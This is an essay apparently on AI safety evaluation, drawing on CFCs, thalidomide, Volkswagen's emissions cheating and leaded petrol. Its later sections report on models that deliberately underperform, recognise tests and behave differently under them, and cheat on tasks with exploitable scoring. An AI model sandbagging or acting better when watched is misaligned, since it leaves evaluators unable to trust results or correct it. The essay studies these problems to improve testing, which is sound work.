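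The United States ended the use of CFCs as spray-can propellants in 1978 but still allowed them in refrigerators. In May 1985, British scientists reported that October ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. Molina and Rowland had not predicted so large a loss in one place because they had considered only reactions between gases, and the Antarctic loss depends on reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required developed countries to halve their production and use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended production in those countries by 1996.

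### What a reviewer in 1930 could have known

Nobody reviewing Freon 12 in 1930 could have predicted its effect on ozone. Scientists knew about the ozone layer, and Gordon Dobson had designed an instrument to measure it in the 1920s. But they only worked out in the early 1970s that traces of another gas could destroy ozone repeatedly. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone found the chlorine reactions in 1973, while studying volcanoes and rocket exhaust. Spray cans, the main source of the pollution, came after the 1930 review too. They grew out of the US Army's use of Freon to spread insecticide during the Second World War.

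However, a reviewer could have asked where the gas goes when a refrigerator leaks or its owner scraps it. It goes into the outside air, so the next question is what removes it from there. The known properties of Freon 12 suggested that very little would, because it didn't burn, barely dissolved in water, and reacted with almost nothing.

This would almost certainly not have stopped the sale. Even in the early 1970s, the two main CFCs made up less than two parts in ten billion of the air, which would have reassured any toxicologist. But the reviewer could have recorded that the gas would build up with no known means of removal, and recommended another review if emissions rose substantially.

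The use of Freon 12 in spray cans should have prompted a second look at the gas, because a spray can releases all of its gas, while a refrigerator is meant to keep it in. Toxicologists reviewed this new use only for its effect on the user. By the early 1970s they had worked out that emptying a can of deodorant in a small bathroom, which takes more than four minutes of continuous spraying, would bring the propellant to about 0.08% of the air. They concluded that normal use was safe. The level of Freon 12 in the open atmosphere was about eight million times lower than in that bathroom, and it already threatened the ozone layer.

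### Effects of AI outside the conversation

AI evaluators already test for some harms to people who never use a model. For example, the biology tests in a system card exist to protect potential victims of a biological attack, most of whom would not be the developer's customers. But those tests measure whether a model gives serious help to a malicious user. They are poor at detecting harm that builds up from millions of ordinary requests, because each request on its own would pass any reasonable test.

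Submissions to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science, have risen suddenly. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, it received about 800 for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665, slightly more than the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had considered likely. They had already limited each author to five papers.

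A correct new proof is a benefit, even if an AI model found it, but the submissions make work for the people who have to read them. STOC's selection committee has 99 members for 1,665 papers, so each member would have to take about 17 even if every paper had only one reader. The organisers also worry about authors who use AI to solve a problem they don't understand and then can't answer questions about it. STOC now requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the work. That adds up to at least 555 hours of video, although nobody has to watch all of it.

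It is too early to say how much harm this has done. The committee announces its decisions in February 2027. Reviewers may use AI to keep up with the submissions. AI is very likely the main reason for the increase, because submissions were flat for two years and then doubled despite the new limit. Other conferences have grown too, including ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, which went from 20,000 submissions to 60,000 in a year. But no one can tell from these totals how many papers exist only because of AI, or which model helped to write them. STOC authors must disclose substantial AI use, so someone could at least count the disclosures.

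### Software flaws found faster than people fix them

The other case concerns open-source software, which anyone may use and inspect and which volunteers often maintain. AI models have become very good at finding vulnerabilities in it, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. On the CyberGym benchmark, models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

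In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find and fix flaws. It also scans open-source projects itself. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals as of 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
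| The firms confirmed it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers responded | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Some flaws skipped the outside review, so the stages are not strictly successive. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the unfixed flaws were reported recently, and fixes take time.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the count is low because VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, used a status label in Anthropic's records that covers only some of the fixed flaws. Comparing fixes with all findings is also unfair, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about.

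The burden on maintainers is clearest at curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in his weekly update of 24 October (Stenberg, 2026) that curl was receiving about ten new vulnerability reports a day. He told a conference that month that each one takes hours to days to deal with (*High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). At only four hours each, ten a day would keep five people busy full time. When curl decided to handle minor flaws in public so that outsiders could help, Stenberg wrote that its main maintainers felt "brought to the brink of what we can muster" (*Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026).

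Better models have increased the burden on maintainers in one respect. In earlier years curl received many reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist, and it stopped paying rewards for vulnerabilities in February 2026. By that autumn most reports were technically sound, but Stenberg says good reports take longer to process. An evaluator who sees a model's CyberGym score rise should therefore expect more work for maintainers.

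In early November, Anthropic sent curl a single email listing 45 vulnerabilities from a scan the project had requested. VulnCheck reports that, of the first 34, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to decide on nine. That is much worse than the 94% that the outside firms confirmed, but this service leaves the checking to maintainers, and the firms count a real bug as confirmed even if the project sees no need to fix it.

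AI-assisted vulnerability reports also help users. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg says that these reports are typically accurate and that ignoring them would leave users vulnerable. The security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year. These flaws existed before a model found them, and fixing them makes users safer. The harms are the maintainers' lost time and the risk that attackers with similar models will find the same flaws before anyone fixes them. The second harm looks small so far, since VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic.

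Holding back one model would not necessarily have spared curl the work of handling the 45 reports, even though their source is obvious. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, thinks other people with capable models would probably have found and reported the same flaws. But Anthropic alone was responsible for some of the wasted effort. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that many of the findings Anthropic had reported were duplicates of its other findings.

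The STOC and curl cases partly resemble the CFC case. In both, reviewers look only at individual uses, while the harm comes from all the uses combined and falls on someone else. But nobody has shown that AI did more harm than good overall in the STOC and curl cases. The people affected also noticed within months and could complain, whereas detecting CFCs in the open air took an instrument that didn't exist in 1930.

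### Following the output before release

An evaluator can start with the tasks the new model does much better than the last one and list who receives the results after the user. A vulnerability report goes to a maintainer, and a proof goes to a conference committee. The evaluator can then multiply the expected number of results by the time a recipient needs to deal with each. At four hours apiece, the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's dashboard would take about 150,000 hours, or more than 80 people working for a year. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the work would need eight full-time people, and nobody has hired them.

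Before release, evaluators could measure the time per report by paying a dozen maintainers to work through a sample of the model's reports. They could record how long each report takes, how many describe real security problems and how many come with a usable fix. The developer could then publish the results beside the model's score for finding flaws.

The evaluator should also identify the people the product will burden and ask them what would help. Aisle is a good example of what this can achieve. Its human staff vouch for its findings and have themselves written several dozen changes to curl. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) reports "nothing but positive experiences" of working with them. KIberblick's publisher, which runs a much smaller scanner, says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, and attributes this to checking each one before reporting it. The publisher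 has a service to promote, but its explanation fits what happened at curl.

The forecast of use is the weak point in this calculation. In 1930, even a careful estimate of CFC emissions would have left out spray cans. An evaluator should write down the assumed volume of use and repeat the calculation when actual use exceeds that volume or a new use appears. This is mostly a job for the developer, because outsiders rarely see how much people use a model or what they use it for.

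### Decisions that belong to regulators

Evaluators can estimate the total harm but have no power to limit it. If DuPont alone had given up CFCs in 1974, its competitors could have supplied its customers. An AI developer that restrains its own model faces the same problem. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by binding whole countries, and officials could check compliance by counting tonnes of CFCs.

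A similar cap on AI output would be much cruder, because a tonne of Freon 12 does the same damage whoever releases it, while one vulnerability report may prevent a disaster and another may only waste the time spent checking it. Regulators could more sensibly require every large developer to disclose the volume of such output, and decide whether developers should pay for the checking it requires. Regulators are also better placed than a company's own evaluators to judge whether safer software is worth the demands on volunteers.

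For now, the people who receive submissions are setting their own limits. STOC allows each author to submit up to five papers, and curl lets each contributor have two proposed code changes open at a time. These limits protect STOC and curl, but an author with a sixth paper can send it to another conference.

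## Checking that the test can reveal the harm

Grünenthal tested thalidomide for one obvious danger, fatal poisoning. Its mice survived 5,000 milligrams per kilogram, which would be 300 grams for a 60-kilogram person, or 3,000 tablets of 100 milligrams each. The result was genuine, but it mostly showed how little of the drug a mouse absorbs. Grünenthal presented it as proof that the drug was hardly poisonous.

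### Why the mice survived

Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, so most of a large dose never reaches the blood. Grünenthal's researchers mentioned the poor solubility in their 1956 paper, but claimed that the animals' survival also "indicates extremely low toxicity". To support that claim, they would have had to measure the drug in the animals' blood or tissues, which *The History of Thalidomide* points out they never did.

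Somers, at the British distributor, also found the drug harmless to mice. But when he published his results in 1960, he warned that the mice might not be absorbing it. It dissolved poorly in body fluids, and injected doses stayed where he put them. He added that he had no method for measuring absorption. Some months later he gave mice the same drug in a different preparation, finely ground in sugar solution, which Grünenthal had just started selling as a sedative supposedly safe for children. This preparation was highly toxic to the mice.

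Somers eventually measured thalidomide in blood. Rabbits that swallowed 150 milligrams per kilogram reached a peak concentration only three times that of people on normal doses. A 100-milligram tablet is about 1.7 milligrams per kilogram for a 60-kilogram woman, so the rabbits took roughly 90 times the dose to reach three times the concentration. Their exposure was fairly close to a patient's, but anyone comparing only doses could have dismissed the malformations in their young as the result of a massive overdose.

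### The false negatives of the 1960s

After the drug's withdrawal, many laboratories gave it to pregnant animals, and some found nothing wrong with the young. Researchers already knew that it harmed human embryos, so they could work out why these tests had missed the harm.

Some of the animals probably received very little thalidomide. In water above pH 6, the drug quickly breaks down into 12 inactive products. Grünenthal's British patent made things worse by stating that thalidomide dissolves in strong alkali, which destroys it at once. In 1966 a group led by Fox reported that injecting the drug into the veins of pregnant rabbits had caused no malformations. Schumacher repeated the procedure and showed that Fox's way of dissolving the drug had broken much of it down, which Fox accepted. How many other studies that found no harm had the same fault is unclear, because many early papers don't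 record how the researchers prepared the drug or how long they stored it.

In other experiments the drug harmed the offspring, but the researchers missed the evidence. Laboratory animals usually give birth at night and eat deformed pups, so a researcher who arrives in the morning may find a small and healthy litter. In the two years after the withdrawal, about 20 papers reported small litters and traces of lost embryos in rats, signs that a count of malformed newborns would have missed. Bone defects are also hard to see in such small animals. King and Kendrick found twice as many in rats after staining the skeletons.

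Mice are a harder case because they may really be resistant to thalidomide. In *Tumour-incidence in progeny of thalidomide-treated mice*, researchers injected females under the skin every day from before mating until they gave birth. The only malformed mouse in the experiment had a treated father and an untreated mother. The researchers attributed the lack of malformations among the treated females' offspring to their mice being insensitive to the drug. They ruled out too low a dose, unless thalidomide works less well when injected under the skin than when fed. But Somers had already reported that injected thalidomide stays at the injection site. The experiment therefore could not show whether the mice were resistant or the drug never reached the embryos.

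### Would pregnancy tests have caught thalidomide?

*The History of Thalidomide* states with certainty that the tests Britain adopted after the disaster would have caught the drug. Shanks, Greek and Greek (2009) disagree in *Are animal models predictive for humans?* They cite a review that covered tests in about 10 strains of rat, 15 strains of mouse, 11 breeds of rabbit and eight species of primate, among others, and concluded that the drug had caused malformations "only occasionally". Neither side is neutral, and *The History of Thalidomide* specifically attacks an earlier book by two of these critics.

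The biology supports the critics on mice. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice don't develop the typical malformations even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, while 0.5 is enough in humans. Donovan, An and colleagues (2018), in *Thalidomide promotes degradation of SALL4*, found a likely reason. Thalidomide makes human cells destroy SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form limbs. It has the same effect in other primates and rabbits, but not in rodents or fish. People born with one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have missing thumbs or shortened arms, and doctors have mistaken some of them for thalidomide victims.

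This explanation is probably incomplete, since thalidomide does deform the fins of zebrafish. *Thalidomide-induced limb abnormalities in a humanized CYP3A mouse model* reports that the drug caused limb abnormalities in mouse embryos given human genes for processing drugs. Another group attributes the resistance of mice to their stronger antioxidant defences. The news report on that work, *New insights into thalidomide-birth defect episode* (2008), refers to tests in mice and rats that showed no risk of birth defects before the drug went on sale. This is a common mistake, as nobody had done such tests.

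Whether pregnancy tests would have caught thalidomide depends on the animal. A test in mice alone would very likely have cleared the drug, and a test in rats might have too, unless someone counted the lost embryos. The British procedure also required rabbits, and Somers produced malformed rabbits at 150 milligrams per kilogram and later at 30. Grünenthal had given rabbits doses of at least 100 milligrams per kilogram for 30 days, about the length of a rabbit's pregnancy. If those rabbits had been pregnant, the company would probably have been warned in 1956.

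The objection that experiments found the harm "only occasionally" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because a count of all the experiments includes those that used spoiled drug. One valid experiment that finds harm is also enough reason for a reviewer to delay approving a sedative.

A better argument for the critics is that the British panel wrote its procedure after thalidomide. The rabbits, the count of lost embryos, the examination before birth and the red dye each deal with a way of missing thalidomide, so the procedure would be expected to catch it. That doesn't show whether it would catch the next harmful drug. Shanks and colleagues want a record of how often a test is right, both when it finds harm and when it finds none, which is reasonable to ask of any safety test.

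### When a low score means a weak test

An AI model can also look harmless because testers give it too few tools or attempts. In April 2024, Meta researchers published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. The best score on its buffer-overflow tasks, which involve a common memory flaw, was 0.05 out of 1. Two months later, Google security researchers gave models of the same generation a debugger and other tools that a human expert would use, and allowed them several attempts. The top score rose to 1.00 on the buffer-overflow tasks, and from 0.24 to 0.76 on a harder group of memory tasks.

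This directly parallels the mouse tests. Meta's researchers tested for the right ability and the models had it, but the way the researchers ran the test hid it.

The computing budget also affects what a test reveals. The AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that models got further in simulated attacks on computer networks when they could use more tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and an attacker can get this improvement just by paying for more tokens.

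Further training can raise a model's test score more than improving the software around it. In 2024 METR found that OpenAI's additional training of GPT-4 raised its score on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points. METR's work on the software around the model added about 8 points, which could have been chance. Outside testers usually can't train the models they test, so their scores may fall well short of what the developer could get.

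Refusals can also hide an ability, so developers test a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual safety training. Anthropic did this when testing whether Claude Opus 5 could run online influence campaigns. The ordinary model refused, which shows nothing about its ability. The helpful-only version tried and still fell well short of running a campaign on its own, which is much better evidence of what the model can do.

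Outside testers often have access only to the finished product. When the firm Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026, about 8% of the tasks went to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's safeguards switched models on certain questions, mostly scientific ones. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. It published two sets of scores, one including the substitute's answers and one counting every refusal as a failure. Both sets measure what a customer would get rather than what Fable 5 can do in biology. The situation is a bit like that of Fox's rabbits, which received mostly breakdown products, except that these testers knew about the substitution.

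Tests can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to estimate an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not estimate a limit from those tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. For the next version, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and ran only a few tests of its own. Users will have months to find better prompts and tools, so testers on that schedule should assume they have missed something.

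### Using a positive control

Toxicologists can check a test with a positive control, a substance they already know causes the harm. If the animals given it stay healthy, something is wrong with the test. Thalidomide became an unintended positive control in the 1960s. Researchers already knew it was harmful, so Schumacher had good reason to suspect the method when Fox's rabbits were fine.

For an AI test, the positive control is a model that is known to have the ability. Researchers can make one by training a capable model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. They then try to recover the ability without the password, using the same methods as on a new model. Greenblatt and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the ability. If a tester's methods can't recover an ability that is known to be there, a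 low score on a new model is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

These controls have also exposed the limits of the methods. In a 2025 exercise at the AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming. A higher score after training may therefore reflect a newly learned ability rather than a hidden one. For a dangerous ability, this distinction hardly matters, because an attacker who can train the model could teach it the same thing.

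One easier check is to have a human expert complete each task with the same tools, which shows that the task is possible. Another is to read the failed attempts and sort them by cause. The model may have refused, hit a broken tool, run out of budget, or made a serious attempt and got the answer wrong. Only a serious attempt is good evidence that the model lacks the ability. Sorting failures this way is the closest thing AI evaluators have to a blood measurement, and it requires only the test records.

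Evaluators should also run the most important tests at several budgets and publish all the scores. If the score is still rising at the largest budget available, they should report it as a lower bound.

### Volkswagen and the test that a product recognises

Some AI models can detect when they are being tested, which no chemical can do. The nearest precedent is the software in about 480,000 diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States from the 2009 model year onwards. It recognised the official emissions test, which takes place on rollers, from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. It ran the full pollution controls during the test and cut them back on the road.

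In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The American limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both met the limit on laboratory rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road, so the researchers could rule out faulty instruments or unusually demanding roads. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on the laboratory test. The company admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

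The regulators had chosen the right pollutant, and their instruments worked. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result every time.

AI evaluators have the same problem as the regulators who tested Volkswagen's cars, since a good result under test may not hold in ordinary use. The comparison is only partial, because Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, and there is no evidence that an AI developer has done the same with safety tests. AI models seem to learn to recognise tests as they become more capable, and developers mostly regard this as a nuisance.

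### How often models recognise a test

Evaluators can look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes during a task. They can also use interpretability tools to look for it in the model's internal activity, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that, in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested. The following month, it left the full results of one set of tests out of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). The tests gave the model chances to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Because the model had often written that it was in a test, Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in real situations of that kind. This was the right decision, but it left nobody with a usable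 measurement of that behaviour.

In April 2026 Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found that it privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to *Evaluation Awareness*. Later figures use a stricter definition. They count transcripts in which the model treats the situation as a test and this affects a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects them from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2:

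| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that a laboratory called Neo Research had found that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

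All these rates may be too low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its own assessment.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test but behaves as usual does not distort the result. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. That is a serious omission for a model with a rate of 43%.

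*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment suggesting that telling the newest models they are being tested can greatly change their behavior. The researcher gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative, and this comparison covers a single task.

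The same researcher's wider benchmark shows how such a model could mislead an evaluator. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts overall, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model, which suggests a big improvement in honesty. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, and peralice thinks it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that is right, it is close to the Volkswagen pattern.

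*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models it studied did worse in safety tests than in similar situations from real use, where the model had to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for substantially raised its score if the description was correct and substantially lowered it if the description was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also tended to have the largest gaps.

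These results may be more consistent than they first appear. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour mentioned a test and also revealed that the test measured behaviour. On this reading, a model that only infers it may be in a test is less of a problem than one that infers what the evaluator wants to see. This reading would also mean that evaluation awareness can cause false alarms as well as false negatives.

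### What a pass is worth

Suppose an evaluator finds 10 failures in 1,000 transcripts, and the model recognised the test in 430 of those transcripts. In the worst case, this awareness prevented every failure in those 430, so all 10 came from the other 570. If those 570 are typical of real use, the true failure rate is about 1.8% instead of 1%, a correction an evaluator could accept.

The other 570 are probably not typical. The clearest signs of awareness in Mythos Preview came mainly from the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which the model learns that a misaligned AI has stolen it, and from scenarios that contained hints of a test. Evaluators use extreme scenarios to test for the worst harms, so a pass is likely to be weakest as evidence about those harms. There may also be no unaffected transcripts to rely on instead, as Anthropic found with Haiku 4.5.

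For each scenario, an evaluator can at least report separate failure rates for transcripts with and without signs that the model was aware of being tested. The evaluator can then change that awareness and measure the effect. Anthropic did this in tests of Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested. If failures rise after such suppression, the original test understated the failure rate, although interfering with a model's internal activity can also make it behave oddly for unrelated reasons.

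The West Virginia researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars in ordinary use. Before a release, the best substitute is to monitor the developer's own staff using the model for real work, as Anthropic already does. OpenAI has begun tracking the difference between test results and real use. Developers could publish that difference in each system card and list the tests for which they have no comparable real situations. The most extreme scenarios will have hardly any real equivalents, so passing those tests should count for much less in a decision to release.

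## Matching the test to real users and real use

In October 1925, government doctors went to Dayton, Ohio, to find out whether leaded petrol was poisoning the people who used it. Their inquiry was far better than Grünenthal's testing thirty years later. It had comparison groups and public funding, and most of the examiners did not know which men used leaded petrol. The doctors reached a reasonable conclusion about the men they examined, but those men were a poor guide to what would happen once nearly every American car burned leaded petrol.

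### The men the doctors examined

The U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) gives a full account. The Surgeon General's expert committee was to report by January 1926 if possible, which left no time to expose new volunteers and wait. Its investigators instead examined people who already used the fuel in south-western Ohio, where it had been on sale since 1923. The examinations in Dayton and Cincinnati took 15 days.

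| Group | Men | Lead exposure | High lead in stools | Stippled blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, Dayton city government | 36 | Ordinary petrol | 6% | 12% |
| Drivers, Dayton power company | 77 | Leaded petrol | 2% | 12% |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers | 21 | Ordinary petrol | 6% | More than the drivers |
| Garage workers and petrol handlers | 57 | Leaded petrol | 15% | More again |
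| Workers at two lead plants | 61 | Heavy lead dust | Over 80% | Over 90% |

"High" here means more than 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash. Stippled cells are red blood cells with dark specks, which lead can cause. Microscopists spent about 600 hours looking for them, and searched each slide for at least 90 minutes before concluding that it had none.

One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number. The other examiners saw only the number, and the first doctor removed buttons that might reveal a man's employer. The lead-plant workers served as a positive control. The doctors found 14 cases of lead poisoning among them by physical examination alone, so the examination could detect ordinary lead poisoning in an adult.

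Leaded petrol made no visible difference among the drivers. The garage workers who handled it had somewhat more lead in their bodies than those who didn't, but the committee detected no symptoms of poisoning after a median of about two years.

The hardest case was the man who filled 50 to 70 tanks a night in the power company's garage, which had almost no ventilation. He reported months of drowsiness, twitching arms and pins and needles, and his field of vision had narrowed. Twelve days before his examination, a hose had splashed at least two quarts of leaded petrol over him. The doctors saw no evidence that lead had caused his symptoms, and two months after the accident he felt well apart from some blurred vision. They may have been right, since the garage also contained enough carbon monoxide to make an observer ill. But the committee's summary mentions him only in a footnote about eye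 irritation.

The investigators also realised that workers made ill by the fuel might have left the job. They asked each man in confidence about rumours of injury, then traced the people involved. A filling-station attendant whose death some people blamed on leaded petrol had died of appendicitis. A woman who had supposedly fallen ill from using leaded petrol worked in a factory that had none.

### Comparison groups that already carried lead

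The men who used ordinary petrol had lead in their bodies too. More than 40% of the 191 drivers and garage workers had worked with lead at some time. In Cincinnati, 95% of the pipes that brought water from the street to the meter were lead. The chemists also tested ten laboratory staff in Washington with no known exposure and found lead in all 20 samples.

Comparing two groups like these shows how much lead the petrol added, which among the drivers was too little to detect. It can't show whether the amount everyone already carried was safe, because if that amount harmed both groups equally, the difference between them would still be zero.

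Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had warned about this before the inquiry began, according to the proceedings of the May 1925 conference. Robert Kehoe had just told the meeting that his laboratory's control animals, which were supposed to be free of lead, had absorbed some. Henderson thought this fairly illustrated what would happen wherever people kept the additive. He also explained why a small addition could matter. Suppose a house painter takes in ten units of lead a day and can get rid of exactly ten. One more unit a day from traffic would build up to 365 units in a year, while a clerk who takes in three units a day could get rid of the extra one.

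Kehoe had spent decades arguing that the lead in people's bodies was natural. Then, in the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists showed that people carried hundreds of times as much lead as they had before the industrial revolution, as Needleman and Gee recount.

The garages themselves were contaminated as well. One small air sample from the Cincinnati garage that serviced only cars on ordinary petrol contained about 160 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, six times as much as a sample from the Cincinnati garage full of cars on leaded petrol. The dust told a more consistent story:

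| Garage | Lead in dust samples (milligrams per gram) |
|---|---|
| Dayton, ordinary petrol | 0.82, 1.65, 2.08 |
| Cincinnati, ordinary petrol | 0.19, 2.40 |
| Dayton, leaded petrol | 3.41, 4.54, 5.82, 22.31 |
| Cincinnati, leaded petrol | 5.18, 17.54 |

Every sample from the garages with leaded petrol contained more lead than every sample from the others, but the committee wrote that its data were too incomplete to show whether leaded petrol increased exposure to lead dust. That was defensible, because with only two garages of each kind, the two leaded garages would have the highest lead levels by chance one time in six. But the obvious next step was to sweep the floors of another ten garages, which would have been cheap.

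### The lead that was supposed to stay in the engine

The investigators measured lead in the air of garages and a lead plant, but not in the street. The committee based its estimate of the public's exposure on a test in the Ethyl company's laboratory. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, reports that the laboratory could not find 70% of the lead in the exhaust and concluded that it "must have remained in the engine". Half of the rest was in the crankcase oil, which left about 15% to enter the air. Reid Hunt of Harvard, a committee member, used these figures to make what he called a "very tentative" estimate that people in the street would breathe very little lead.

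A rough calculation shows that the 70% figure can't be right for a car in ordinary use. The proposed regulations allowed one part of the additive in 1,260 parts of petrol, or about 3.2 grams of lead per gallon. A car that burned 400 gallons a year would take in nearly 1.3 kilograms of lead, and 70% of that is about 900 grams. No engine could collect that much metal every year and keep running. The additive was sold mixed with bromine compounds to carry the lead out through the exhaust, and the share that escapes was later measured at roughly three-quarters.

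Kovarik suggests that lead builds up inside an engine at first, and that the laboratory mistook this early phase for normal running. If so, the test was too short, and the laboratory wrongly assumed that the lead it failed to find had stayed in the engine. It could have checked by taking the engine apart and weighing the deposits.

The human study had a related weakness. A car's exhaust mostly reaches people outside it, so the power company's drivers were not especially exposed to lead from their own cars. They shared the streets with the city's drivers, and leaded petrol never made up more than 5% of sales in either city. Comparing the two groups therefore tested little more than the effect of the time they spent in their garages. To learn how the fuel affected a whole city's air, the investigators would have needed a city where most cars used it, and none existed yet.

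### Children and the missing follow-up

All 252 subjects were adult men. The examiners recorded the ages of the subjects' children but did not examine any of the children. Children take in more food, drink and air relative to their weight than adults do, and they put dusty hands in their mouths. Lead harms their developing brains at levels that cause no obvious symptoms.

Doctors in 1925 could not have known how low those levels were, but they knew that lead poisoned children. An Australian doctor had traced ten cases to the paint on verandas and window frames in 1892, and American doctors had reported the death of a child who chewed the paint off a crib in 1914. A study of Dayton's children would probably not have settled the question, because leaded petrol was still scarce and lead paint was common. It would have been most useful as a baseline, because doctors who measured lead in a few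 hundred children in 1925 and again in 1935 could have seen how much the fuel was adding.

The committee's seven members (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) wrote that they had studied relatively few people, and for a short time given how slowly lead can do harm. They warned that if leaded petrol became widespread, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us". Even the slight storage of lead they had seen, they wrote, might eventually cause poisoning in susceptible people, or chronic diseases that were harder to recognise. They urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the investigation.

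These warnings proved remarkably accurate. But they came after the report's finding that there were no good grounds for prohibition, and that finding was not conditional on further study. The Surgeon General couldn't have enforced such a condition anyway. Henderson had pointed out at the 1925 conference that the Surgeon General could not even order an investigation that cost public money without a special act of Congress. Henderson said the law would already have covered petrol if it were a food.

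The Public Health Service never carried out the research. In 1926 it recommended a limit of three cubic centimetres of additive per gallon. The Ethyl company quickly accepted this limit, which removed much of the pressure for binding rules. For the next forty years the industry paid for all the studies. The regulations that the Service proposed to the states included regular blood and stool tests for at least 40 men, but these were to be workers who mixed the additive into petrol, so the plan would not have tested the public.

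Meanwhile, exposure increased greatly. Before the makers suspended sales in May 1925, they had distributed about 300 million gallons of leaded gasoline in 27 months. Even at the maximum strength, it contained less than 1,000 tonnes of lead. By the mid-1970s, American cars were releasing about 200,000 tonnes a year, more than 400 times the earlier annual rate.

### DES and the change of use

Leaded petrol was used in growing amounts for the same purpose, but with DES both the amount and the purpose changed. In 1941 the FDA approved DES for relieving menopausal symptoms, treating two kinds of vaginal inflammation, and stopping milk production after childbirth. None of these uses involved a fetus. The FDA's evidence came from women who were past childbearing, had just given birth, or had another reason to take a small amount of oestrogen.

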